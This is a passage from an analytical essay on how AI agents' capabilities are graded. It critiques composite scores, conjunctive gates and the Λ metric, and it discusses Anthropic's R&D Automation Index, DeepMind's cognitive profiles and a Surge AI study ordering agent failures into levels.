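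A single number can also hide a weakness that a gate would catch. To make such weaknesses harder to hide, Chojecki proposes an optional "jaggedness penalty", which multiplies the composite by the square root of the lowest axis score divided by the median one. Self-Improving has a lowest score of 0.23 and a median of 0.51, so its composite would drop from 0.43 to 0.29. The penalty signals unevenness, but readers would still need the nine axis scores to find its source.

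### Effort concentrated near a threshold

If a school's rating depends on how many pupils pass, its teachers have a reason to concentrate on those close to the passing score. Suppose each hour of extra teaching raises one pupil's score by one point. Forty hours could then bring twenty pupils who are 2 points short up to the passing score, or one pupil who is 40 points short.

Ho's *Beyond the Bubble* refers to growing evidence of targeted teaching and disproportionate gains among pupils near the cut score, citing Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) among other studies. These gains are real for the pupils concerned, but they make the pass rate rise faster than overall performance.

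No comparable evidence seems to exist for AI developers and capability levels. OpenAI used a favourable harness for GPT-6 Astra's headline score, but that was a choice about how to present results, not about what to train the model to do. The effect may be weaker than in schools, because few customers or regulators yet reward a particular level and general training improves many abilities at once. But a developer whose agent misses a gate by 0.02 on one axis has an obvious reason to work on that axis next.

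In his "playbook" for moving from AAI-3 to AAI-4, Chojecki advises developers to track a target for the composite and reallocate resources "to ensure the composite crosses it". He suggests putting the most resources into the axes where each unit produces the largest proportional gain, adjusted for the axes' weights. Developers who do this could neglect an important weakness that takes a lot of resources to fix. A conjunctive gate instead encourages work on the weakest axis, which may be what its designer wanted.

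Researchers could look for the effect by checking whether unusually many agents score just above a threshold and unusually few just below it. Near a safety trigger, where a higher score brings extra duties, the pattern would be reversed. This pattern could also come from repeated testing or selective publication, so researchers would need the number of attempts and the unpublished results. They would also need many more agents than have been placed on most ladders.

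### Why one number can't replace several gates

Chojecki's optional continuous score, Λ (lambda), is meant to show movement between levels. It combines two quantities:

Λ = α*U* + (1 − α)*M*.

*U* is the agent's composite after one of the two conversions, relative to a point near the top of the scale. *M* rises with the agent's rate of self-improvement and approaches 1 when improvement is very fast. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

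Fixed cutpoints on Λ cannot in general recover the discrete levels, though Chojecki claims that the levels are "retrievable" this way. With such cutpoints, an agent would be at AAI-2, for example, if its Λ lay between the cutpoints for AAI-2 and AAI-3. Two agents with the same rate of improvement provide a counterexample. The first barely meets all nine axis thresholds for AAI-2, with a self-revision score of 0.01, and has a composite of 0.24. The second, the version of Self-Improving with a memory score of 0.10, fails the memory threshold but has a composite of 0.36. Any cutpoint low enough to admit the first agent to AAI-2 also admits the second.

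Different weights wouldn't solve this. As long as a high score on one axis can offset a small loss on another, some agent just below one threshold will outrank an agent that meets them all. A single number can reproduce the requirement to meet every threshold only if it is built from that requirement, for example as the agent's smallest margin over any threshold. This margin is 0.01 for the original Self-Improving agent at AAI-2 and −0.12 for the Orchestrator at AAI-3, which falls short on economic throughput. Reporting this margin alongside the level would be useful, although noise in the axis scores tends to push it down.

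Λ has other problems as a record of capability. Chojecki states that *U* lies between 0 and 1, but with the odds conversion it is negative for any composite below 0.5. The mixture can also rank a weak agent above a strong one. Suppose we use the other conversion with equal weights, a near-top point of 0.99 and Chojecki's sharpness setting at 1. An agent with a composite of 0.90 that has stopped improving gets a Λ of 0.25, while an agent with a composite of 0.20 that is improving at twice the reference rate gets 0.42. An investor may care about the second agent's growth, but someone who needs work done today should choose the first. Publishing the composite and the rate separately avoids this confusion.

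### Shares, curves and profiles

Another kind of hybrid assigns levels to pieces of work and reports how much work is at each level. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, does this with autonomy levels for the company's AI research and development. At level AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic put the share of work that Claude leads at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

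This share can rise gradually, whereas a single level for the whole company would stay the same and then jump. But it has the same weakness as a proficiency rate. If nearly all the work moved from the lowest level to the one just below AL4, the share that Claude leads wouldn't change. Publishing the share of work at each level would show that movement.

The index also depends on what Anthropic's employees let Claude do, so part of the rise may reflect greater trust rather than greater capability. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. If they tend to overstate Claude's role, the index will be too high. The February figure limits how large this error could have been at that time, because a rater that wrongly assigned 5% of all other work to AL4 would have reported at least 5%. The error could have grown since, for example if more of the work is now close to the AL4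 boundary.

Chojecki's "Delegability Frontier" is a curve that shows the best average quality an agent can reach with different amounts of human help, and so how much work people can hand over at a given quality. Suppose an agent reaches a quality of 0.90 with ten interventions, 0.80 with five and 0.60 with none, while its successor reaches 0.92, 0.86 and 0.70. If straight lines connect these points and the required quality is 0.75, the delegable share of the range from ten interventions to none rises from 63% to 84%. If the required quality is 0.65, the share rises from 88% to 100%. The size of the improvement again depends on the threshold, but the full curves show that the successor is better at every level of help.

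Chojecki also summarises the curve by the area between it and the required quality. This area can grow even if the agent gets worse without help, because a large gain with plenty of help can outweigh that loss, so a larger area is not equivalent to improvement at every level of help, although Chojecki treats it as such. He calculates the areas for his invented agents with a different formula, which measures how often results exceed each possible quality. That area is the average quality and contains no information about human help.

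In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a "cognitive profile" that scores ten faculties separately, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, an assessor calculates the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. If a system is in the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning, the profile shows both scores instead of combining them into one that would hide the weakness in learning.

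The published profiles are hypothetical, and tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) still have large gaps. Percentiles also bring back the problem that Ho described. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation moves a system from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but from the 98th only to the 99th. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, the profile can't show any further progress.

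Even in this framework, Burnell and colleagues use gates to interpret the results. They single out systems above the human median on all ten faculties, and systems in the 99th percentile on all ten. These rules are conjunctive, so a single unlucky score can keep a system out of either group. But a reader who has the full profile can see which faculty kept it out.

### Whether capabilities come in ordered steps

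A ladder of capability levels describes agents well if they acquire the capabilities in the same order. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report some evidence of such an order in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, a study from the data company Surge AI. They tested models on 150 tasks as customer-support agents for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts, and sorted the failures into five levels.

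| Level | Capability | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool use | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2 | Planning | Two models searched for orders without first looking up the product's ID |
| 3 | Adaptability | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing and never tried "VortexLabs" |
| 4 | Groundedness | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 although its instructions gave the year as 2025 |
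| 5 | Common sense | GPT-5 tried to rename an account when the customer was only giving her name |

Weak models failed mostly at the first two levels and strong models at the last two. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks. These were the leading models of late 2025, so the success rates are out of date, but the order of the failures is still interesting.

Some of that order may come from the method. A model that can't use the search tool never gets far enough to show whether it has common sense. Suppose every task needs all five capabilities in turn, and an agent has the same chance of success on each. If that chance is 70%, 36% of its failures will be at the first level and 9% at the last. If it is 90%, the figures are 24% and 16%. Failures seem to shift to higher levels even though all five capabilities improved together. This can't explain why the strongest models failed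 mainly at the top two levels, so some capabilities probably did improve earlier than others. But Ritchie and colleagues leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so nobody can yet tell how large that effect is.

Ritchie and colleagues' own examples also include exceptions to the hierarchy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented a customer's email address, a failure of groundedness, and then recovered by trying another search, which required adaptability. GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as a ticket's status instead of its priority, a basic mistake in tool use. The researchers acknowledge that development is "not strictly linear" and that the capabilities can overlap and evolve in parallel. They present the hierarchy as a way to diagnose weaknesses, which doesn't require a strict order.

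A stronger test would measure each capability with separate tasks, so that failing at one couldn't hide an agent's other capabilities. With five capabilities that an agent either has or lacks, there are 32 combinations, and only six fit a strict ladder: none, the first, the first two, and so on up to all five. If nearly all agents fell into those six, a single level would describe them almost completely. But if many had common sense but poor tool use, or planned well but couldn't adapt, two agents at the same level could need different improvements.
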